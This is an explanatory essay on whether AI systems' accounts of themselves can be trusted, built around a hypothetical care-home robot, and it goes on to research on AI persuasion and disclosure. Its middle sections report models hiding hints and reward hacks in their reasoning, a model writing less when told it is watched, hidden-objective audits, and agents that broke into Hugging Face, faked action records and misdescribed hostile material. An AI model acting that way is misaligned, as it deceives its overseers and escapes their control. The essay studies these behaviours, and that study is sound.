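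A buyer needs a way to specify how fully a robot must be able to answer questions about itself. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, has a standard for this, IEEE 7001. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the draft, treats transparency as something that people can measure and test, and distinguishes five groups with different needs, including users and accident investigators. The final version was published as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022).

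Each group has its own scale of levels. For users, the draft's lower levels require clear documentation and then interactive training. At level three, the user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level four, what it would do in a given situation. At level five, the system explains itself continuously and adapts its explanations to the user. A robot needs level three to answer Mrs Adler's question, "why did you say that?" Wachowiak and colleagues' participants rated questions about possible problems most important, and most of these need level four.

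### Mrs Adler's four questions

Suppose the care home's robot combines these designs. A BDI program selects its goals and plans, and a recorder stores every step. The program leaves one thing to a neural network, which has learned from residents' past reactions and estimates how likely each possible remark is to keep a resident indoors. The invented log for that afternoon reads:

| Time | Record | Entry |
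|---|---|---|
| 16:02:10 | Event | Mrs Adler puts on her coat |
| 16:02:10 | Beliefs | Dark in 15 minutes; 3 °C outside; no carer free; daughter rang between 16:00 and 17:00 on 5 of the last 14 days |
| 16:02:11 | Goal | Keep residents indoors after dark, to prevent falls (setting turned on by Mr Hale, 12 October) |
| 16:02:11 | Plan rejected | Ask a carer to walk with her (requires a free carer) |
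| 16:02:11 | Plan adopted | Persuade her to stay in |
| 16:02:12 | Network's estimates | Mention the cold: 0.46. Mention the cold and her daughter: 0.91 |
| 16:02:14 | Speech | Mentions the cold and her daughter |
| 16:03:05 | Observation | Coat off, seated |
| 16:03:05 | Next step | At 16:30, check on her; if she has her coat on, repeat the remark |

**"What do you know about me?"** The program selects the beliefs that concern Mrs Adler. It can reply, "I have a record that your daughter rang at about this time on five of the last fourteen days." Mrs Adler can then decide whether five days in fourteen is "often", as the robot had told her. The log covers only what the program looked up for this decision, so a complete answer would also need a list of everything else the robot stores about her.

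**"What are you trying to achieve?"** Wang and colleagues' participants found answers that gave only the goal almost useless, so the program adds the circumstances that led to the plan. "I am trying to keep you indoors after dark so that you do not fall. Mr Hale turned on that setting in October. I would have asked a carer to walk with you, but nobody was free." The log records the goal as her safety, not an easier evening for the staff, but the robot kept her indoors because no carer was available.

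**"What will you do next?"** The program reads out the next step of the plan: "At half past four I will check on you. If you have your coat on, I will mention your daughter again." The plan might change if a carer becomes free. Mrs Adler may not like the answer, but she knows what to expect and can object beforehand.

**"Why did you say that?"** This is the question Mrs Adler cannot answer from the log. The log shows why the robot set out to persuade her, and that the remark about her daughter had the higher estimate, 0.91 against 0.46. It does not show why the estimate was higher, so she cannot tell whether the chance of a call affected it.

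A language model working from this log could easily give a reason that the log does not contain. It would find the record of the daughter's calls and might reply, "I mentioned your daughter because she sometimes rings at this time." The daughter does sometimes ring then, but nothing in the log shows that the robot mentioned her for that reason. A truthful reply would be, "I compared two remarks, and the one about your daughter seemed more likely to keep you indoors. My records do not show why."

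An engineer could change one record, setting the daughter's calls to zero. If the estimate stayed at 0.91, the chance of a call had made no difference. But this experiment on the robot needs a copy of the network as it was that afternoon, before it learned anything more.

The home could also have the BDI program, rather than the network, choose the robot's remarks. A rule might let the robot mention a relative's call only if that relative has rung on most afternoons recently. The log would then contain the reason for any such remark, and the robot would not have made the remark on this afternoon. But somebody has to write such rules beforehand, and residents will say and do things that nobody thought of.

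### Where the records run out

All these methods take their answers from explicit records, but a learned neural network, like the ones Matthias discussed, does not store its reasons that way, so it has no entry for "daughter may ring" that a program could look up. Sakai and Nagai make a similar point about machines that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. The only reason such a machine can give is that it expected its action to earn the most total reward, and Mrs Adler can learn no more than that from the figure 0.91.

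Winikoff suggests that his method might extend to other kinds of agents. Researchers would observe what an agent does in different circumstances, draw a graph of its habits and use the graph to ascribe beliefs and intentions to it. This could make a robot's behaviour easier to predict. But the reasons given for that behaviour would come from the observers' description, and the robot may not have used anything like them to decide.

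The difficulty grows as neural networks take over the planning too. *LogLook* (2026) describes a recorder for robots whose plans come from a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. After each action, the recorder logs the command and the gripper's opening and height, or notes that the action did not take place. It works independently of the model, so the model cannot leave anything out of these entries. However, the model still has to judge whether the action achieved its purpose, and its plan appears only in notes it writes itself.

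If Mrs Adler's robot worked like this, its log might contain a note such as "She should stay in because the path is icy." The log would prove that the model wrote the note, but not that the ice affected what the robot told her.

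## Can a machine's account of itself be believed?

Suppose the care home buys a newer robot that runs entirely on a language model. It makes the same remark about the daughter, and when Mrs Adler asks why, it replies, "The path was icy, and I thought hearing from your daughter would do you more good than a walk." This sounds better than anything the old robot could read from its log, but it would sound just as good if it were false.

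A language model writes its answers in small pieces, choosing each one to fit what came before. It first learns to do this by predicting huge amounts of human writing, in which people often give reasons for what they do. Further training rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Ordinarily, no one at either stage compares the reason a model gives with the process that produced its behaviour. The people who rate the answers see only the words, so they rate a plausible reason as highly as the true one.

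The robot's answer may still be true. When the model processes the conversation again to answer Mrs Adler, it repeats much of the computation it did when it made the remark, and it may be able to use that in its answer. But it could also base the whole answer on the written conversation and general knowledge about old people and ice. A different model, or a neighbour who had overheard them, could then have given the same answer. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the behaviour, and we can't tell from the wording of the robot's answer whether it does that.

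Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning deserves more trust than an explanation given afterwards because it can influence the act, though whether it did has to be tested.

### Ignorance, confabulation and deception

If the robot's answer is false, it matters how it came to be false. The robot may be ignorant of what caused its remark, in which case it should have said "I don't know". It may be confabulating, a term doctors use for patients with memory loss who fill the gaps with invented stories and believe them. A machine does something similar when it gives a reason without having access to the real one and without aiming to mislead. Or it may be deceiving Mrs Adler, which means it has the true reason in some usable form but gives a different one because that serves a goal. In the last two cases, the robot lacks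 even the weaker sincerity that Kropf asks of care robots, which is that their words reliably express what guided them.

The robot's words can be identical in all of these cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence. An engineer could change what depends on the answer. A confabulating robot should tell anybody the story about the icy path, whereas a deceiving one might tell the engineer about the staff shortage and Mrs Adler about the ice. He could also ask about harmless remarks whose causes he already knows. If the robot explains those correctly and goes wrong only when the truth is embarrassing, ignorance is a poor explanation. Researchers would have more reason to suspect deception if they found that the network was representing the staff shortage while it composed a sentence about ice.

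None of this is conclusive. A model may have learned in training to speak soothingly to residents and plainly to technicians. Its answers would then vary with the listener even though nothing in it aimed to mislead anyone, but the people who trained it that way might be deceiving people.

### Planting a cause

The usual test of a chain of thought is to add something that could change the model's answer and see whether the model mentions it. The model first answers a multiple-choice question unaided, then answers it again with a hint towards a different answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) uses a line saying that a Stanford professor favours that answer. Like other such studies, it counts only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint very probably caused those switches, so one would expect an honest account to mention it.

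Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, from a user's opinion to an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it on average 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. One hint was a message that somebody had gained unauthorised access to a system and found the right answer there. The chain of thought mentioned using that hint in 41% of cases for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left the hint out were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

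Training did not solve the problem. Rewarding Claude for correct answers to harder questions made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit planted flaws in the scoring to earn rewards. They did so almost every time, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

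So a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is almost no evidence that the model didn't use one. But the 2025 paper with the Stanford professor argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint might prompt a model to reconsider an option and find good arguments for it, and those arguments might then determine its answer. The written reasoning would be true but incomplete. The paper also warns against simply searching the text for the hint, since a model can mention it without being influenced by it. Its experiments used small and medium-sized models, the largest with eight billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about the biggest systems.

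This is a fair point about the word "faithful", but it would be little comfort to Mrs Adler. If the robot truthfully lists the ice, the dark and her fall last winter but leaves out the staff shortage, she learns several things but still doesn't know whose convenience the remark served. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability" because a model can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor when it omits factors that mattered.

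In another test from the same survey, researchers cut a model's chain of thought short, reword it or insert a mistake, and see whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer did not depend on the written reasoning. An engineer could try this on the robot whose log contained a note about an icy path by deleting the note, letting the model carry on from there, and seeing whether it still mentioned the daughter.

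### A model that is harder to read

The models in Chen's study are now old. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which models that reason before answering were substantially more faithful than models that don't, though the comparison used only one kind of hint. That result suggested faithfulness might improve, but the newest evidence suggests otherwise.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a safety document that reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. According to the passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, OpenAI uses monitorability to mean the extent to which the model's reasoning contains incriminating information about its own misbehaviour. The company measured this both with the model left alone and with the model given an incentive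 to evade the monitor. In one evaluation, just telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

Writing less when watched isn't the same as writing something false, although we would expect a deceiver to change its behaviour when watched. The cause of the change is not yet clear. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a post reported by The Stack that the company was investigating why monitorability is falling. He said he was deeply worried, because monitoring the chain of thought is a core part of OpenAI's safety strategy and has "no good substitute now".

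OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* is less alarming. It reports no sign that the model hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that Astra could evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitors. Overall, Astra also breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. All of this could be true even if Astra's accounts of itself have become less reliable. The findings would reassure someone who wants to know how often robots misbehave, but they don't show whether the one remark Mrs Adler is asking about can be believed.

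Astra's design may make its successors' reasoning harder to check. It reportedly uses a "looped" design, in which the network passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work before producing text. In *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (Fortune, 2026), several safety researchers said they were less alarmed about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. If other companies take the technique further, the steps that matter might never appear as text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

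### Asking a model what is on its mind

Even if a model's written reasoning is unreliable, the model may be able to report directly on its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) points out that conversation alone cannot settle this, because genuine and confabulated reports read alike. His solution, which Anthropic first published in 2025, was to put something into the model's internal state himself, so that he knew the right answer.

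He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as bread. He then added this pattern to the network's activity while it was working on something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. The most capable models he tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. When he injected the pattern at the best place and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. These were not lucky guesses, because the models hardly ever claimed to notice a thought when he had injected none.

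Another of his experiments comes closer to Mrs Adler's question. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model apologised and called it an accident. But if he also inserted the matching concept into the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for choosing it. The model therefore seems to have been checking its earlier state, which is real evidence of introspection. It also seems that a model can have enough access to its earlier state to tell that it meant a word, and still invent the reason.

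Researchers have since repeated the injection test in large open models, with less encouraging results. The models could often detect that something was wrong but not identify what it was. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple, and wrong guesses came sooner than right ones.

Lindsey calls the capacity highly unreliable and dependent on context, though he thinks it may grow as models improve. Even a much better score wouldn't show that a model can correctly explain why it said something, which is harder than noticing that bread is on one's mind. The robot might correctly report that it was "thinking about" the daughter when it spoke, but Mrs Adler could have worked that out herself.

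### Rewarding confessions

A different approach is to reward the model for telling the truth. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After a version of GPT-5 had given its main answer, they asked it for a separate report on which instructions it should have followed, whether it had followed them, and where it was unsure. They rewarded this report only for its honesty, and nothing the model admitted in it affected the reward for the main answer.

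Across tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, not only those in which the model misbehaved. If a model broke its instructions in a fifth of cases, 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess to more than one violation in five. Joglekar and colleagues describe the improvement from training as modest. They attribute many of the missing confessions to the model not realising it had done anything wrong, which would be ignorance rather than deception.

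The method works only if a person or another model can judge whether the confession is honest, so it works best for misconduct that leaves traces. If the robot had told Mrs Adler that her daughter "often" rings at four, a grader with the call records could reward it for admitting that five days in fourteen is not really often. It would be harder to reward the robot for giving its true reason for mentioning the daughter, because the grader would already have to know that reason. This training might therefore make the robot much more honest about what it did but only slightly more reliable about why.

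### Looking for an objective the model conceals

All this assumes that the questioner can recognise a good answer, which is harder when the model has something to hide. *Auditing hidden objectives*, a post introducing Anthropic's research on this problem, compares it to that of King Lear, who judged his daughters by what they said and showed him.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025), one team trained a model to do whatever it thought the scoring programs used in its training would rate highly, even when it recognized that the ratings were flawed. For instance, it had read that these programs give high ratings to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes that don't suit it. The model also learned to conceal this objective. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then tried to find it.

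Three of the four teams succeeded. They had access to the model, its training data and its internal workings, and they combined all of these. One of their tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features that people can try to label. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed.

One team's failure is weak evidence that nobody could find a hidden objective by questioning. Marks and colleagues found questioning useful alongside the other methods. The teams with more access also had the training data, which may have helped them more than inspecting the network's internals did. In addition, the experimenters had trained the model to hide its objective. An ordinary care robot would not have had that training, so asking it directly might reveal more.

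Others can now repeat the exercise, because Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that has the same objective and also conceals it. A small follow-up, *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, found features whose activity differed depending on whether such a model concealed its objective or confessed it. But the difference disappeared when the analysis covered whole conversations instead of only the model's replies. Some of the features also reflected phrasing the model already used before it was trained to deceive. It would therefore be a mistake for a care home to rely on these features to detect whether a robot is lying.

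### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack without any human asking them to. Two people from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out why the agents had done this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

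The investigators reached these findings without questioning the agents. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still available, but they used it to help read the evidence. The only people they interviewed were nine OpenAI researchers.

Instead, they had an unusually large record, with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour and listed every motive they could find. They found that 97 agents were seeking information about the program that would score their work, or access to it. Eighty-nine were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and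 21 aimed to help other agents. When each agent was assigned a single main motive, it was the scoring program for about 60 of them and solutions for about 30.

METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal the answers. Other evidence fits this. Many of the agents had already decided that their tasks were impossible, so the answers would have been of little use to them. Within hours of making contact, they had also found a trick that would have earned full marks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they didn't rely on it. Without their reasoning, an investigator could see hundreds of agents ignoring an easy success and doing something far harder, but not the false belief that explains why.

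There is also some reason to think this reasoning was candid, since it is full of admissions. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents were less candid in what they wrote for outsiders. One described hostile material it was submitting to Hugging Face as routine diagnostics. If someone from Hugging Face had asked that agent what it was doing, its answer would probably have been no more honest.

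An event log can check what a machine says only if the machine cannot write to it. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions to fool the scorer they imagined, and about 7% of the transcripts contain successfully faked actions. The fakes it found were small and obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. METR also searched for agents planning to manipulate their own chain of thought and found no evidence of it. Investigators who trusted the action log over the agents' stated thoughts, as seems natural, would have been relying on the record that some agents were trying to forge.

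The inquiry's weak point is that machines did most of the reading. METR had no time to inspect the list of motives in detail, and the figure of 97 out of 100 is less exact than it looks. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When the first copy analyzed the false "diagnostics" label, it did not say explicitly that the agent was being deceptive. METR asked a second copy to review the case, and it replied that the first might have overstated the problem. Since the same model had taken part in the attack, METR says it could not rule out that the copies doing the analysis had lied.

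Questioning the research model might have added something, although a fresh copy would have remembered nothing. If the investigators had given that copy an agent's transcript up to the moment the agent joined the attack, it would have recomputed roughly the states the agent was in, which no human witness can do. They could then have told it that nobody would read its transcript and seen whether it still joined. This would test the explanation in a way that reading the transcripts cannot, though it would have to be run somewhere safe.

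### People misreport their reasons too

Norvig, the Google researcher who doubted that machines should have to explain themselves, argued that people don't know their own reasons either. The classic evidence is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they set out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 shoppers which was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the experimenters suggested it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

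Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases infer the causes of their behaviour rather than observe them. They rely on the same ideas about what usually influences people as anyone else would. In several of their studies, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation named the same influences as the people who had been in it. A language model that composes a plausible reason from the conversation is doing something very similar.

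The comparison is a good answer to anyone who would reject a machine's account merely because it might be a reconstruction, but it doesn't show that a machine's account is as good as a person's. Nisbett and Wilson were writing about the causes of judgements and behaviour, and they accepted that people know much about themselves that observers don't, including their plans and what they are paying attention to. A human carer who talked Mrs Adler out of her walk might be wrong about why he thought of her daughter, but he would hardly be wrong about whether he was trying to keep her indoors. A language model's account of the same conversation could be wrong on both points.

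People also have long experience of judging one another's excuses. Mrs Adler knows roughly when a tired carer is likely to make his motives sound better than they are, and other people at the home can tell her whether he is usually honest with them. She has no such experience with a machine. If the same model runs in a thousand homes, it may also give the same false reason in all of them, and residents who compare its answers will mistake their agreement for confirmation.

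Nisbett and Wilson's use of outsiders suggests a way to check the robot's account. The home could show the conversation to a different model and ask it why the robot mentioned the daughter. If the other model's explanation is as accurate as the robot's, the robot has shown no special knowledge of itself, and Mrs Adler should give its account no more weight than an outsider's guess.

### Cross-examining a machine

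Police officers and lawyers ask a witness the same question several times because it is hard to keep the details of an invented story straight. An engineer can put Mrs Adler's question to the robot a hundred times, each time from the same starting point and with no memory of the other attempts. If the robot blames the ice in 40 of its answers, the cold in 35 and her cough in the rest, nothing in particular determines the answer. But if it blames the ice every time, that may show only that it has a habit of saying so. Consistency is weaker evidence from a machine than from a human witness, who has to remember what he said before.

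The engineer can learn more by rerunning the event than by repeating the question. As in the test for NAO and Tom's secret, he can change a single fact, such as the ice or the number of carers on duty. If the robot still mentions the daughter when there is no ice, the ice was not a necessary reason for mentioning her. This is the main advantage a machine has over a person as a witness, because nobody can rerun an event for a person with one fact changed.

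Checking a machine's account against records, much as a court would, can refute a factual claim. If the weather station recorded four degrees above zero all day, there was probably no ice. But even if the records confirm a fact, it may not be the reason the machine acted, as with the rust on Hooker's robot.

Looking inside the network has no real counterpart in human testimony, since nobody can read a witness's motives from a brain scan. For now, specialists can sometimes use this method to learn what a model is representing, as in the audits, but it takes a lot of work and the results need checking against other evidence. A home would use it, if at all, after a serious incident.

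It may be easier to give a robot the equivalent of a witness's reputation. The maker could test each version in hundreds of conversations, planting a cause that demonstrably changes what the robot says, such as a staff shortage, and publish how often the robot names that cause. If it did so in a quarter of cases, as Claude did on average in 2025, residents would know how much weight to give its explanations. The robot could still behave better in tests than at home, so the maker would have to make the test conversations look like ordinary ones.

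Mrs Adler can't do most of this from her chair, but she can ask the manager whether it was icy, and ask the robot to separate what is in its records from what it supposes. She can also test its answer to "What will you do next?" If it says, as the old robot did, that it will check on her at half past four, she can put her coat on five minutes earlier and see what it does.

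## What should a machine that persuades people have to reveal?

Even if the robot has passed its tests and Mrs Adler can believe what it tells her about itself, the home still has to decide what the robot must tell her. An evening walk takes a carer about twenty minutes, so the home saves staff time whenever a resident stays indoors. So far the robot has had no duty to mention this.

People tend to treat the facts in a piece of advice as a fair sample of what the adviser knows. If a neighbour with nothing to gain mentions the cold and the daughter's calls, Mrs Adler can assume he would also have mentioned that the path was dry and well lit. The robot selects remarks that will keep her indoors, so it would have left that out. Everything it says may be true and still give her a one-sided picture. She needs to know whose aim the advice serves before she can weigh it.

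Persuasion is a reason to question a machine even when there has been no accident and the machine is easy to understand. Someone who persuades another person uses her judgement to get what he wants, so he arguably owes her what she needs to judge well. That would give her a claim to an answer, which Tigard's argument did not provide. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, similarly object to covert influence because it conceals a purpose.

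When a doctor asks a smoker about his grandchildren, she doesn't add that she is trying to make him quit, but he knows what doctors want. Mrs Adler took the robot's remark for conversation. This difference answers the objection that people persuade each other all the time without announcing it.

### Four possible disclosures

A persuading machine could reveal four things, and in the care home they would come to this:

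- That it is a machine, which Mrs Adler already knows.
- Who directs it or pays for it. Mr Hale turned on the setting, and the home pays for the robot.
- What outcome it is trying to bring about. It is trying to keep her indoors after dark.
- What it knows or infers about her. It has a record of her daughter's calls, and an estimate that mentioning them will keep her in.

A machine can tell the truth about one of these without disclosing another. The robot could truthfully tell Mrs Adler that the goal in its log is to prevent falls, and never mention staff time. To learn about that, she has to be told both who directs the robot and what they stand to gain.

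### How persuasive machines are

These disclosures are worth requiring only if machines are good at persuading people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models argued for a set position, and people rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after. Of eight strategies, supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average.

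The researchers also used a language model to check 466,769 of the claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive, since a model told to invent facts made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to make many claims runs short of true ones.

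Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled people in typed conversations, which the previous study had not done. They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Against 19 professional canvassers, the AI's lead was 5.9 points.

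In another of their experiments, people had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When people were asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This fading would be little help to Mrs Adler, because she decides on the spot whether to go out and may hear the remark again tomorrow.

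How far these results apply to a care robot is less clear. The AI seems to have outperformed the debaters because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A robot that speaks a sentence or two to a woman in a coat lacks that advantage, but it may have spent weeks trying out remarks on her and recording which ones work. The 2025 study found a small benefit from tailoring, but it relied on people's stated opinions and personal details, so we can infer little from it about the effect of such trial and error.

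Listening critically doesn't seem to offer much protection either. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). If people can't judge the claims, knowing something about the speaker becomes more important.

### Does disclosure protect people?

Telling people that a machine is talking to them has very little effect on whether it persuades them. Earlier evidence was mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But people can judge an argument less persuasive and still change their minds because of it.

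In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. Most people believed the label. Support for the policies rose by almost 10 points on average, and the label made no significant difference to that or to people's willingness to share the message. Older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, which could matter in a care home, though age was the only one of five characteristics that made a difference.

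Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an AI label with a much fuller disclosure in live conversations. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to support a policy and to hide that aim. Support rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label of the kind that European rules now encourage. The label could hardly have helped, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot.

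A third group saw the same label on a card that also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instruction to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Afterwards they were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing back in their heads more often. The experiment did not measure whether they later acted differently. People in this group also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, so an honest campaigner loses some goodwill by disclosing this information.

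Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the card caused the effect. That matters for the care home, since learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose would make most people wary. A robot that openly says it wants Mrs Adler to stay in has no such orders to reveal, so its disclosure might have a smaller effect.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. In the study, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as risky decisions with their money. For about half of them, an interface pointed out the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than the other participants' did, and they thought its advice more biased and less useful.

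The interface worked because it had access to the chatbot's plan for each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's answers hardly matched theirs. Someone who overheard the robot talking to Mrs Adler would probably do no better, so a reliable disclosure has to draw on the robot's records.

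Neither experiment shows that disclosure makes people better at telling good advice from bad. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that their card reduced persuasion on all 60 policies they used, and the hidden aims in the other experiment were all harmful. If the path is icy, a resident who has learned to discount the robot could ignore a warning she needs. The robot should therefore tell her its aim and also give her facts she can check.

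Disclosing a sponsor has had less effect than disclosing an aim. Companies already place adverts around chatbots' answers. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show some users adverts below its responses, where people can at least tell them from the advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a chatbot that advertised through the advice itself. They randomly designated a fifth of a catalogue as sponsored and asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from it. Of those using an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22% chose one, compared with 61% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

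The researchers warned some participants that the chatbot would promote certain books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". These participants were better at naming the promoted books afterwards, scoring 35% against 18% for those who got no warning or label. But 56% of them still chose a promoted book, which was not significantly different from the 61% in the other group. A modest effect remains possible, since the two groups were recruited a few weeks apart, but the label clearly changed awareness more than behaviour. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed which books had sponsors without seeing that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. Mrs Adler might likewise hear "The home pays for me" without connecting it to the robot's arguments.

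There is less evidence about revealing what a machine knows about its listener. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which people saw political adverts that suited their personality. A pop-up warning that the style seemed tailored to them had no meaningful effect on how persuasive they found the adverts. But the warning didn't include what the advertiser knew about them. Hearing "when I mention your daughter, you stay in on nine evenings out of ten" might affect Mrs Adler differently, and nobody seems to have tested that kind of disclosure.

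### Has anyone questioned the persuader?

In all these experiments, people learned about the persuasion from a card, a label or an interface. No published experiment seems to have let people question a persuading machine that had to answer truthfully. People could ask Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, or the one that Smith and colleagues built, any question they liked, but both chatbots had instructions to hide their aims.

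Some related work comes close. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tests whether conversational systems say they are machines when asked directly, but that is only the least useful of the four disclosures. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user's request of about thirty tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. A well-chosen request can evidently make a machine less persuasive, but that is different from getting it to explain itself. Asking outright may achieve nothing. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a model that had a hidden objective and hadn't been trained to admit it almost always denied having one.

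So the evidence more directly supports giving people a notice than letting them ask questions. Questions also help only people who think to ask them, and in the book experiment only 22% of those who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias.

The robot should therefore reveal its aim without being asked, and it could do so in the remark itself. "I'd like you to stay in, because it will soon be dark and no carer is free to go with you" is hardly longer than what it said about the daughter. Mrs Adler could then ask about the rest, including what the home gains and what the robot has recorded about her. Interviews that Smith and colleagues held with 12 people while designing their interface support stating the aim first and leaving the rest for questions. People mostly ignored a panel that listed everything, but they read short tags and opened them when they wanted to know more.

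### When the answer is also persuasion

A robot that has to answer questions about itself gets another chance to persuade. In the book experiment, chatbots whose recommendations carried the "Sponsored" label sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. When Mrs Adler asks why the robot is trying to keep her indoors, it might say that a resident broke her hip on that path last winter and that Mrs Adler's daughter worries about her. Both statements could be true, and they might persuade her more than the original remark did.

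Even a frank answer about staffing could put pressure on Mrs Adler. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosing an adviser's bias sometimes made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. If the robot explains that a walk would leave the other residents without a carer for twenty minutes, she may stay in for their sake. That is fine, because the reason is real and she can weigh it for herself. But the robot would be acting wrongly if it gave her this reason because it had learned that she is considerate.

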